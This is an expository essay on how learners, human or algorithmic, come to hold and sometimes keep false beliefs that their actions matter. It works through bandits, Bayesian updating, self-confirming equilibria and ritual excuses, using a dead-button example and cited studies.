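# Learning that one's actions do not matter, and the cost of false beliefs in control

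## What does it mean for an action not to matter?

A false belief in control is the belief that one's actions influence something that would have happened the same way without them. A gambler who blows on the dice may hold one. A pigeon or a computer program may also hold one, in a looser sense, if it has learned by trial and error to repeat a movement that achieves nothing. Psychologists study this mistake in people as the "illusion of control". Machine learning researchers, who study programs that improve through experience, often treat it as a problem of exploration or of cause and effect. All these cases involve a learner, meaning anything that adjusts its behaviour to what it has observed, and an action that the learner may keep putting time or effort into.

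Suppose a learner can press a button or leave it alone in each round. A light comes on at random in half of all rounds, whether or not the learner presses. The learner gains 1 when the light comes on and loses 0.1 for each press, so it averages 0.4 a round if it presses and 0.5 if it doesn't. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always presses earns about 100 less than one that never does. But it sees the light come on about 500 times, each time just after a press, and ends with a total reward of about 400, which doesn't look like failure.

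Buttons like this exist. According to CNN, only about 100 of New York's 1,000 crosswalk buttons work, and the "close door" button in an American lift does not make the doors close any sooner for ordinary passengers. Ellen Langer, the Harvard psychologist who pioneered the idea of an illusion of control, told CNN that a useless press "hardly has a cost", and that doing something usually feels better than doing nothing. She is probably right about crosswalk buttons, and if the pleasure of pressing outweighs the effort, the press is not a waste. The button that costs 0.1 has no such benefit, and although the cost is small next to the reward, it recurs.

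### Contingency

Suppose the learner presses in 500 rounds, leaves the button alone in another 500, and the light behaves exactly as its odds suggest.

| | Light on | Light off | Share of rounds with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 250 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Not pressed | 250 | 250 | 0.5 |

The contingency between press and light, which psychologists write as delta P, is the probability of the light when one presses minus its probability when one does not. Here it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, credit the measure to the psychologist Lorraine Allan and give an example in which the outcome occurs in 16 of 20 trials with a supposed cause and in 16 of 20 trials without it. Delta P is again zero, even though the outcome follows the cause 80% of the time. The success rate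 when the cause is present carries no information about influence until one compares it with the rate when the cause is absent. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, asked people to make this comparison from 60 trials of choosing between two responses.

A table of past rounds can still mislead. Suppose the machine hums in half of all rounds, and the light comes on in 80 per cent of the rounds with a hum and 20 per cent of those without. A learner that presses only when it hears the hum will record the light after 80 per cent of its presses and 20 per cent of its non-presses. Its table shows a delta P of 0.6, even though the button still has no effect. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish "seeing" how often the light accompanies a press from "doing", which concerns how often the light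 would come on if one made oneself press. The two frequencies agree when the decision to press is unrelated to anything else that affects the light, for instance when the learner decides by tossing a coin. Under that condition, a delta P of zero means that pressing has no influence on the light, at least on average. From here on, the term delta P assumes that this condition holds.

### Dominated actions

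What the learner earns in a single round depends on its choice and on the light.

| | Light comes on | Light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Leave alone | 1 | 0 |

Pressing is 0.1 worse in both columns. Decision theorists call an action dominated when some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Pressing a dead button is therefore dominated, and we can tell this without knowing how often the light comes on.

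The argument has a hidden premise, that the action does not affect which column occurs. Comparing the rows column by column is legitimate only when this is true. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His table has the same shape as the button's, with effort in place of the 0.1, but his reasoning fails because studying raises his chance of passing. The payoffs alone don't show whether an action has such an effect.

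If a press did raise the chance of the light, its average gain would be delta P × 1 − 0.1, so pressing pays only when delta P is above 0.1. A button with a delta P of 0.05 has a real effect, but each press loses 0.05 on average. To stop wasting money, a learner therefore doesn't have to prove that its influence is exactly zero, only that it is too small to justify the cost of pressing.

### Bandits and regret

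Computer scientists call repeated choices of this kind bandit problems, after the casino slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of K options ("arms") in each of T rounds. It collects and sees the reward from that arm but learns nothing about the others. Choosing whether to press the button is a bandit problem with two arms, pressing it and leaving it alone.

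The usual yardstick is regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. When each arm has a steady average reward, Slivkins writes it as

R(T) = μ\* × T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)),

where μ\* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm chosen in round t. For a learner that always presses, R(1,000) = 500 − 400 = 100. For one that presses 50 times and then stops for good, it is 5. In this problem regret is simply 0.1 times the number of presses.

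Learning about the button is harder for a standard bandit algorithm than for a person. The person knows that each press reduces the reward by 0.1 and only has to learn whether pressing affects the light. The algorithm sees only the rewards, which are 0.9 or −0.1 for pressing and 1 or 0 for not pressing. It has to detect an average difference of 0.1 between the two options, when individual rewards typically differ from their average by 0.5.

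### Three ways of having no influence

Someone who complains that nothing they do makes a difference could mean that they cannot affect what happens now. With the button, for example, pressing it in a given round does not affect the light in that round.

They could also mean that they cannot affect the situations they will face later. The standard model of how actions affect later situations is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each pair of state and action, a number of steps, and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. Actions can affect later states because p depends on a. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real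 World*, draw the MDP with an arrow from each action to the next state. Beside it they draw, without that arrow, a contextual bandit, which is a bandit in which the learner sees some facts about its situation before choosing. A doctor who treats a stream of unrelated patients is in roughly that position, because the choice of drug matters a great deal to the current patient but does not affect which patient comes next.

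Most practical problems mix the two. The operator of a dam decides how much water to release, and Maran and colleagues describe the water level by the rule

next level = level + inflow − release.

A dam operator's releases change the water level, but the inflow depends on the weather, which the operator can't affect. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) splits a shop's problem in the same way, with customer demand outside the agent's control and stock levels responding to its orders. Knowing this split is useful because, as Maran and colleagues point out, it is pointless to look for effects of one's actions on the uncontrollable part. They give an algorithm that does no deliberate exploration, which works because the weather unfolds in the same way whatever the operator tries. The algorithm needs to know in advance how releases change the level,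 which is a strong assumption, though a natural one for a dam.

The line between what an agent's actions affect and what they don't is often an approximation. Maran and colleagues treat share prices as independent of a small investor's trades, an assumption that would not hold for a very large fund. They concede that even a dam's inflow, from which they subtract evaporation, could depend slightly on the operator, since a higher water level can mean a wider surface from which water evaporates.

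The last possibility is that another party will behave the same way whatever one does. Many parties do react. Slivkins mentions a shop whose discount on a new product wins over customers who later pay full price, and a website whose users get used to a new layout and grow dissatisfied with the old one. But a player in another room who must choose without learning one's own choice cannot react to it. The two choices may still match if the players think alike, in which case one's choice is evidence of the other player's choice but does not influence it.

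These claims are separate, so a learner can be right about one and wrong about another. A street vendor's price determines whether a passer-by buys today, even if tomorrow's passers-by never hear of it.

It is easy to run them together because of a word. Bandit theorists often imagine that an opponent sets the losses, and they call some opponents "oblivious", which sounds as if the learner's choices made no difference at all. The definition is narrower. For Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, an opponent is oblivious if the loss in round t depends only on the action in round t:

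f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) = f_t(x′₁, …, x′_{t−1}, x_t)

for any two histories of earlier actions. Such an opponent might as well write out the whole table of losses before the first round. Suppose the entries for round 7 are 0.2 for going left and 0.9 for going right. Going left saves 0.7, so the present choice matters very much. But nothing the learner did in rounds 1 to 6 put those numbers there, and nothing it does now will change the entries for round 8. The vain hope is to take the 0.9 today in order to earn gentler treatment tomorrow.

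More broadly, an environment is oblivious when what the learner hopes to influence does not depend on its actions. The button fits both senses. If the sequence of lights is fixed in advance, the table of losses has two columns that differ by exactly 0.1 in every row. When an opponent responds to past choices, ordinary regret loses its plain meaning, so Arora and colleagues replace it with "policy regret", which also counts how the opponent would have reacted to different behaviour.

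### Why the error is hard to notice

A learner that presses in every round fills in the top row of the contingency table and leaves the bottom row empty. It knows what followed each press, but not what would have followed if it had not pressed. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes hard, avoids a crash and wonders: "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" Slivkins makes the same point about an algorithm that only chooses arm 1: "how would it know if arm 2 is better?"

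More data of the same kind need not help. Suppose a learner always presses and is considering two hypotheses. Under "dead", the light comes on half the time whether or not the learner presses. Under "live", it comes on half the time after a press and never otherwise, so delta P is 0.5. The probability the learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed outcome under the two hypotheses. After a press, light and darkness each have a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is always 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however many times the learner presses.

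A single round without a press is different. If the light comes on, "live" is finished, since it gave that event no chance at all. If the light stays off, the odds on "live" double, so a learner that began at even odds moves to two in three. Observations from rounds in which the learner holds back are withheld-action evidence, and here they are the only kind that can tell the hypotheses apart. (A learner that already knew how often the light comes on by itself could learn from its presses alone.)

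Let q be the probability the learner gives to "live". Since the button is in fact dead, q is the learner's false belief in control. The learner expects a press to gain 0.5q − 0.1 in the current round, which is positive whenever q is above 0.2. So a learner with a q of 0.3 that takes the better-looking option each time will press forever and lose the full 100 over 1,000 rounds, even though it thinks the button is probably dead and calculates correctly.

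Learners that sometimes hold back have a milder version of this problem. Chow and colleagues note that people who can choose when to apply a supposed cause tend to apply it more often than not, which leaves them few chances to see how often the outcome occurs without it. Chance alone will also produce runs in which the light seems to come on more often after a press.

The question is which learners stop pressing, how many rounds they need, and how much they lose before they stop. Stopping is also risky, because if the button worked, a learner that gave up on it would lose 0.4 a round, four times what it loses by pressing a button that does nothing.

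## When can evidence remove a false belief in control?

Suppose a learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and is what economists call myopic, meaning that in each round it chooses the option with the higher expected payoff for that round alone. It faces the same dead button as before. The light comes on in half of all rounds whatever the learner does, and the learner gains 1 each time the light comes on and loses 0.1 for each press. Whether it ever stops pressing depends partly on how confident it is that the button works, but much more on exactly what it thinks the button does.

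### A belief that wears away

Suppose the learner is weighing the truth, that pressing has no effect, against the belief that the light comes on with probability 0.8 if the learner presses and 0.2 if it does not. Call this the 80–20 belief, and let q be the probability the learner gives it. A press raises the chance of a light by 0.6 if the belief is right and by nothing if it is wrong, so the learner expects to gain 0.6q − 0.1 from a press. It presses as long as q is above 1/6.

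Every press is also a test. Under the 80–20 belief a light after a press has a probability of 0.8, when the true figure is 0.5, so each light multiplies the odds on the belief by 1.6. Each dark round multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Lights and dark rounds are equally common, so the logarithm of the odds changes on average by

½ ln 1.6 + ½ ln 0.4 = −0.223.

Natural logarithms measure evidence in units called nats, so a press yields about 0.223 nats of evidence for the truth.

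A learner with a q of 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and stops pressing once they drop below 1 to 5. The odds have to shrink by a factor of 45, whose natural logarithm is 3.81. At the average rate of 0.223 per round, the false belief lasts about 17 rounds and costs about 1.7. The number of rounds varies a good deal with luck. Five dark rounds at the start would end the pressing, while a learner that has stopped may start again, because a dark round without a press fits the 80–20 belief fairly well. Counting these relapses, the average learner presses about 22 times.

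A learner that starts out more confident takes only a little longer to give up. Each tenfold rise in the prior odds adds ln 10 / 0.223, or about 10 rounds, and increases the loss by about 1. A learner that starts out a million to one in favour of the button gives up after about 69 rounds and loses about 7.

### A belief that does not

By contrast, pressing provides no evidence against the 50–0 belief, the one from the end of the previous section that the light comes on half the time after a press and never otherwise. A learner with a q above 0.2 therefore presses for ever, and its loss grows without limit.

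Starting with q below 0.2 reduces the risk of a lasting false belief but does not remove it. A learner that starts at 0.01 is almost certain that the button is dead, so it does not press, and the first light it sees without a press ends its belief in control. But each dark round without a press doubles the odds that the button works, and if the first five rounds are all dark, q rises above 0.2. The learner then starts to press and never stops. This happens to one in 32 such learners.

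Other beliefs fall between these two, and evidence can remove them in principle but hardly does in practice. Someone who thinks the light comes on 55% of the time after a press and never otherwise is only slightly wrong about how often it follows a press, so each press gives them very little evidence against the belief.

| Chance of light with a press / without | Evidence per press (nats) | Rounds until a prior of 0.9 gives way | Loss |
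|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.223 | about 17 | about 1.7 |
| 55% / 0% | 0.005 | about 740 | about 74 |
| 50% / 0% | 0 | never | 0.1 a round, for ever |

### The equal-likelihood condition

Bayes' rule shows what separates the first row from the last. If a learner takes actions a₁, …, aₙ and sees outcomes o₁, …, oₙ, its posterior odds on a false belief are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each round:

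P(oₜ | aₜ, belief) / P(oₜ | aₜ, truth).

The belief survives for ever if, for the action a that the learner keeps choosing,

P(o | a, belief) = P(o | a, truth) for every possible outcome o,

because every ratio is then 1. If the two sides differ for any outcome, the logarithm of the ratio is negative on average, and repeating the action drives the odds towards zero.

The condition applies only to the chosen action. A belief can be wrong about the alternatives by any amount, as long as it makes the chosen action look best, since otherwise the learner would switch. The 50–0 belief is exactly right about rounds with a press and wrong only about rounds without one, which never occur. Economists call this state a self-confirming equilibrium. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains that it arises because people can't learn the consequences of things they don't do.

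Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved a version of the condition for bandit problems. Their greedy algorithm has a finite list of possible reward models. In each round it finds the model that best fits the data so far and plays the arm rated highest by that model. They call a rival model a "decoy" if the arm it rates highest earns exactly what the model predicts but is worse than another arm. The 50–0 belief is a decoy because it values pressing at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is what pressing really earns, but values not pressing at 0, when the true value is 0.5. The 80–20 belief values pressing at 0.7, so experience contradicts it.

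If a decoy exists, a greedy algorithm that starts with one sample of each arm has some chance of playing the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Without a decoy, regret grows at most logarithmically. Slivkins and colleagues concede that the chance of getting stuck may be very small even when a decoy exists.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that a learner with a whole range of actions usually fails to escape a false belief in control, even though varying an action would reveal its effect. In one example, a firm's sales are α + βx plus random noise, where x is its advertising effort, α is what it would sell without advertising and β is the effect of advertising. Effort x costs x²/2, so a myopic firm that estimates the effect at b chooses x = b. Suppose that advertising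 does nothing (β = 0), but the firm estimates the effect at b = 1 and its baseline at α − 1. It chooses x = 1, expects sales of (α − 1) + 1 = α, and gets α on average. Its sales give it no reason to revise its beliefs, so it pays ½ in every period for no return. The same happens with any nonzero b if the firm underestimates its baseline by b².

Unlike the button-presser, this firm keeps adjusting. Each new sales figure shifts b a little, the firm changes its effort in response, and the variation in effort provides information about β. But the shift in b is proportional to the gap between today's effort and the past average, so a small gap produces a small revision, which produces another small gap. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps shrink so quickly that the total information the firm will ever gather is finite. For almost every true value of α and β, the estimated effect settles on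 a wrong number with probability one. "Almost every" allows exceptions, and an effect of exactly zero could be one. A second theorem covers that case. It shows that if the firm starts out confident enough and close to one of the unsurprising wrong beliefs, it stays close with a probability as near to one as desired.

They also simulated 2,000 advertisers whose advertising had a real effect of 10 and who all started with the same prior, centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods, 44% overestimated the effect and 56% underestimated it, and only chance events in their sales determined which. The theorem guarantees that the estimate will be wrong, but the error may be small, and a firm with a small error loses little.

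All these learners ignore the value of information, but learners that care about the future can also keep false beliefs. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) extends the result to any learner that discounts the future at all. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) argues that some superstitions, but not all, survive patient rational learning.

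### Certainty

Unlike the advertisers, who were open to changing their minds, a learner that gives the 80–20 belief a probability of exactly 1 can't be moved by evidence. Its prior odds are infinite, and they stay infinite however many times they are multiplied by 0.4, so it will keep pressing through any run of dark rounds. A prior of exactly 0 is just as permanent, so a learner that rules out a working button will never come to believe that one works.

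When a learner has ruled out the truth but still considers several false beliefs, evidence can strengthen one of them. Suppose it gives "dead" a probability of 0 and divides its confidence between the 80–20 and 50–0 beliefs. Both beliefs recommend pressing, so it presses, and the light comes on half the time. That is evidence against 80–20 and for 50–0. The learner updates correctly on its data and becomes increasingly sure of 50–0, which pressing can't refute.

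### "The ritual was done wrongly"

People seldom start with a belief as well protected as 50–0, but they can turn 80–20 into something like it by adding an excuse. *When Rituals Fail* (Hong, 2025) collects examples from anthropology. Bronisław Malinowski reported that Trobriand Islanders blamed failed magic on a misremembered spell, a broken taboo or someone else's counter-magic. E. E. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations that the Azande gave for their poison oracle's errors, including old poison and angry ghosts. Philosophers of science call such additions auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions that connect a central belief to what people observe. When an observation conflicts with the central belief, people can blame one of these assumptions instead.

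The button shows how this works. Suppose the learner thinks that the light comes on with probability 0.8 after a proper press and 0.2 otherwise, and that it botches half its presses without noticing. Its predicted chance of a light after a press is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is the true rate. The equal-likelihood condition now holds, and presses no longer provide any evidence. A press still seems worthwhile, because it promises to raise the chance of a light from 0.2 to 0.5. The learner expects to gain 0.3q − 0.1 from it, and so presses for ever if q is above 1/3.

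Is this reasoning rational? Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that it can be, using a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be the belief that a ritual works and a the belief that someone performed it properly. Suppose that a failure is impossible if both are true and certain otherwise. Then

P(h | failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Someone who is 90% sure that a ritual works and 50% sure that it was performed correctly is still 82% sure that it works after a failure. If they had been 90% sure that it was performed correctly, they would drop to 47%. So it is correct, not wishful thinking, to blame a failure on the weaker of two beliefs. Gershman adds that excuses protect a belief this well only if people consider just a few of them and each would make the failure almost inevitable.

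In the formula, a failure always lowers belief in the ritual to some extent, and Hong emphasizes this. He cites followers who left the Millerite movement in nineteenth-century America when the world did not end on the predicted date, and people who doubt privately while still taking part in public. He argues that such doubts rarely accumulate across a community, because people forget failures or don't report them, and because each doubter sees others performing the ritual and assumes they believe in it. Many rituals also take little effort, so even a doubter may think them worth continuing.

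But "always" depends on the assumption that a useless ritual is certain to fail. Rain sometimes falls anyway, and sick people recover. For the learner that thinks it botches half its presses, a dark round has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the button works, so a dark round does not lower its belief that the button works. Hong's own example of predicting the sex of an unborn child also violates the assumption, because such predictions presumably fail only half the time. The assumption also implies that a single success would prove that the ritual works, since a useless ritual could never be followed by the desired result. The formula therefore suits an isolated anomaly better than a long record of mixed results.

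Whether an excuse is rational depends first on how plausible it was before the failure. Suppose the learner gives "dead" a probability of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 between the plain 80–20 belief and the version with botched presses. Evidence will remove the plain version. If the botched version began above 0.05, it then has a probability of more than 1/3, which is enough to keep the learner pressing for ever. If it began at 0.01, "dead" ends up ten times as probable, and the learner stops. A learner who follows Bayes' rule cannot invent the excuse later and give it whatever probability would save the belief.

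An excuse for failures must also apply to successes. If a learner thinks it botches half its presses, it should treat a light after a press as weak evidence that the button works, because many of those lights would have followed botched presses. Suppose someone instead counts every light at full strength, multiplying the odds that the button works by 1.6, and excuses every dark round, multiplying them by 1. After ten lights the odds will be 110 times higher, however many dark rounds came in between. No prior justifies this, because the two factors imply that a press of a working button brings light with probability 0.8 and darkness with probability 0.5, which add up to 1.3.

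Some excuses can be checked independently. Gershman tells how the astronomer Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. Both excuses were reasonable when he made them, and it took further observation to show which was right. The botched-press excuse can also be checked, because it protects the belief only in rounds when the learner presses. In rounds without a press, the learner expects a light 20% of the time but sees one 50% of the time, so each round provides, on average, the full 0.223 nats of evidence against the belief.

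There is good evidence that people readily produce such explanations, but much less that they weigh them correctly. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 people short reports "of uncertain validity", followed by facts that conflicted with them. In one, a psychologist's sketch described a cold, self-centred student, who then turned out to be training to teach disabled children. Only 37% of explanations questioned the original report, while about 52% added something new, for instance that the student had had a hard childhood and wanted to help others. The share that questioned the report varied widely by subject, and was 8% for the story about the student but 60% for one about physical events. The study recorded which explanations people gave, but not how probable they had thought those explanations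 beforehand, so it can't show whether they were reasoning well.

Gershman describes a more direct test, in which people searched for gold by choosing between two mines. Some knew that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. People learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, consistent with Bayes' rule. They also showed an overall bias towards good news, which does not follow from the rule. Gershman considers it an open question whether people are rational in the way his account describes, and thinks they almost certainly do not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

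### A world that keeps changing

So far the learner has assumed that the button either always works or never works. If it instead thinks the button might change at any time, old evidence counts for less, and even the 80–20 belief can last for ever.

Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, proposed that people make an assumption of this kind without noticing. They reanalysed an experiment in which people pressed one of two buttons to report whether they saw a small "o" or a large "O". The order was random, yet people responded faster when a letter continued a recent run or alternation, and more slowly when it broke the pattern. Yu and Cohen compared two Bayesian learners. One assumes that the probability of a repetition is fixed, so short runs affect its estimate less as data accumulate. The other assumes that on each trial this probability stays the same with probability α and is otherwise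 redrawn from the original prior, so its estimate keeps fluctuating with chance runs. The effect on people's response times was as strong in the second half of the session as in the first, which fits the second learner, with α at about 0.77. This learner's estimates are close to those of a simple forgetting rule that gives each observation a little over half the weight of the one after it.

Now give the same assumption to a learner that starts with a probability of 0.9 on the 80–20 belief. At the start of each round, its belief is

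0.77 × (its belief after the last round) + 0.23 × 0.9.

The second term alone is 0.207, above the threshold of 1/6. No run of dark rounds, however long, can stop this learner from pressing, so it loses 0.1 a round for ever on a belief that would otherwise have lasted about 17 rounds. The figure of 0.77 comes from a test of reaction times, so it may not carry over to decisions about costly actions. But the false belief can also return under a much milder assumption. If the learner thinks that the button has only a 1% chance of a fresh start in each round, its belief falls below the threshold, but five dark rounds in a row are enough to bring it back, which happens by chance about once every 60 rounds.

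People seem to forget in this way when choosing between uncertain rewards. In *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence*, Harlé, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to play 20 short games with two lottery arms, whose chances of paying out stayed fixed during each game. The 16 healthy participants still gave more weight to recent results. Under the changing-world model, a learner's estimate for an arm it has abandoned also drifts back towards its prior, so a learner that began with a high estimate for an arm will eventually return to it. The group was small, however, and such forgetting may have causes other than a belief in change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* attributes the effects of recent runs to limited mental resources, because precise beliefs take more mental effort to maintain.

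It can be reasonable to assume that the world changes, but a learner that is certain of it can't discover that its world is steady. Buttons break and get repaired, and Yu and Cohen point out that truly random sequences may be rare in nature. They also show that a learner can estimate the rate of change from its own observations, and a learner that is unsure whether its world changes can come to accept that it is steady. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst calculates that a Bayesian who is unsure whether a process is steady, prone to switching or prone to streaks gives "steady" an average probability of 83% after 50 observations. The learner with α fixed at 0.77 can't reach that conclusion after any number of observations, because its prior probability for a steady world is zero.

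## Do patience and experimentation cure the error?

The learner that holds the 50–0 belief and presses forever considers only the current round. A learner that cares about future rounds has a reason to leave the button alone occasionally, since learning that the button does nothing would save it 0.1 in every later round.

### The price of a test

Suppose the learner values a reward in the next round at a fraction d of the same reward now, a reward two rounds away at d², and so on. Suppose it also gives the 50–0 belief a probability of 1/2. A press is worth 0.4 whether or not the button works. Skipping a press is worth 0.5 if the button is dead and nothing if it works, or 0.25 on average, so testing the button by skipping one press lowers the expected reward in that round by 0.15.

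The test settles the matter only if the light comes on. That has a probability of 1/4, because the button has to be dead and the light has to come on by chance. The learner then saves 0.1 in every later round, which is worth 0.1 × (d + d² + …) = 0.1d/(1 − d) today. The test pays if

¼ × 0.1d/(1 − d) > 0.15,

which means that d must be above 6/7, or about 0.857.

If the light stays off, the learner's belief that the button works rises to 2/3. A second test would sacrifice more, about 0.233, and would reveal the truth with a probability of only 1/6, so it is worthwhile only if d is above 14/15 (about 0.933). A learner with d = 0.9 is between the two thresholds and tests exactly once. If the button is dead, the light stays off in half of such tests, and the learner then goes back to pressing forever, more convinced than before that the button works.

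The same calculation gives the threshold for any number of tests. After k − 1 dark tests, another test is worthwhile if 1 − d is less than 1/(2ᵏ⁺² − 1), so each dark test roughly halves how impatient a learner can be and still want to continue.

| d | Most tests the learner will make | Chance that it presses a dead button for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1/4 |
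| 0.99 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 0.999 | 7 | 1/128 |

Patience makes the lasting error rarer, but no learner with d below 1 is sure to escape it. Learners who never escape are unlucky, but their reasoning is sound. After four dark tests, the odds are 16 to 1 that the button works, and if it does, each further test loses 0.4.

### Paying for low unemployment

A learner that has permanently gone back to pressing is in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* traces to a 1993 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about what would have happened if a player had acted differently.

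Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give an example from economic policy in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A policy maker chooses between high and low inflation. She gains 2 if unemployment is low and 1 if inflation is low. Unemployment will be low whatever she does, so low inflation would give her 3. But she thinks that low inflation causes high unemployment, so she expects only 1 from it. She keeps inflation high and gets 2, just as she expected. (The paper gives her payoff as 1, which is what she wrongly expects from low inflation, but its own numbers give 2.) She loses 1 in every period to keep unemployment low, when it would have been low anyway.

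Real central banks were probably not stuck in this way. The example simplifies a model by Sargent, Williams and Zha, who argue that a self-confirming equilibrium does not explain why US inflation accelerated in the 1970s or why it fell sharply in the 1980s. In their account, policy makers misunderstood the link between inflation and unemployment but revised their views as data came in.

### Old habits and new ones

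The policy maker's mistake lasts because she already keeps inflation high. Suppose instead that she had always kept it low, and an adviser persuaded her that raising it would reduce unemployment. Because she knew well how the economy performed under low inflation, she would see that the change brought no improvement and eventually go back. Fudenberg and Levine connect this case to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold when the policy changes. Governments that act on such an estimate do damage, but the results also give them evidence that it was wrong.

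To compare the two cases, Fudenberg and Levine use a bandit with two arms. The old policy has a known average payoff of 0. The new one yields 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, with an unknown probability of success. The learner's beliefs about that probability follow a beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work like a tally of past successes and failures. The learner adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure, and expects an average payoff of (α − β)/(α + β) from the new policy. It weighs the value of information correctly. Once it returns to the old policy it stays there, because the old policy provides no further information about the new one.

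Their measure of success is "learning effectiveness", the share of its discounted time that the learner spends on the policy that is really better:

λ = (1 − d) × E[I₁ + dI₂ + d²I₃ + …],

where Iₜ is 1 if the learner uses the better policy in round t and 0 if it doesn't. The average loss per round is 1 − λ times the true difference between the policies. Fudenberg and Levine ran 10,000 simulated trials for each set of values. In the table, each row pairs a bad new policy that looks good with its mirror image, a good new policy that looks equally bad.

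| True difference | Expected difference, with the wrong sign | d | λ, bad new policy looks good | λ, good new policy looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

The zeros are for learners that never try the new policy. In the fourth row, pessimism based on the equivalent of only one success and three failures makes a fairly patient learner give up 0.5 a round forever. Its counterpart, which wrongly adopts a bad policy on equally little evidence, spends nearly half its discounted time on the right policy.

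A learner patient enough to try a good new policy can do better than one that has to unlearn a bad one, because the action that provides the information is also the better action. But a few early failures can still make the learner abandon the good policy. In the second row, the good policy succeeds 60% of the time, and the four in ten learners that fail on their first attempt immediately return to the old policy and never try the new one again.

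The difference comes from what the learner already knows. A learner that takes up a new habit can compare the results with its record from before, while one that has always pressed has no such record. The result therefore depends on the old policy's payoff being known and steady. Failed experiments can still lead to large losses. In the third row, the learner that adopts the bad policy loses nearly as much as the one that never tries the good policy.

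Mistakes about untried actions can be expensive in the laboratory too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Responders knowingly lose money when they reject ungenerous offers. According to Fudenberg and Levine, proposers unknowingly lose three to five times as much by not making the most profitable offer. Proposers have little reason to experiment, because they usually play only about ten rounds and need several to learn how often responders reject a given offer.

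Seeing the alternative tried doesn't always correct a false belief. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that believes countries must grant monopolies to foreign investors to attract them. Occasionally, one of two countries refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency sees no investment in the country without a monopoly and concludes that its policy works. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and welfare in each would be 4 instead of a little over 3. Monopolies affect where the investment goes but not how much there is, and the agency can't tell the difference when only one country refuses at a time.

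### The river and the lightning

In their 2006 paper on superstition, Fudenberg and Levine asked which false beliefs would survive among people who live long and care almost as much about the future as about the present. Their example is the second law in the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws. It let an accused man leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to rest on the belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. But if people would believe that, why did the authorities use witnesses and a river when they could have simply taught that lightning strikes criminals?

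Fudenberg and Levine argue that the belief about lightning would not last. Young people with long lives ahead of them have good reason to commit a few crimes and see what happens, just as a patient learner skips a few presses. Most of them would find that lightning is no more likely to strike them than before, and would keep committing crimes. Game theorists call this false belief "one step off the path" because it concerns the direct result of departing from normal behaviour, which anyone can do at any time.

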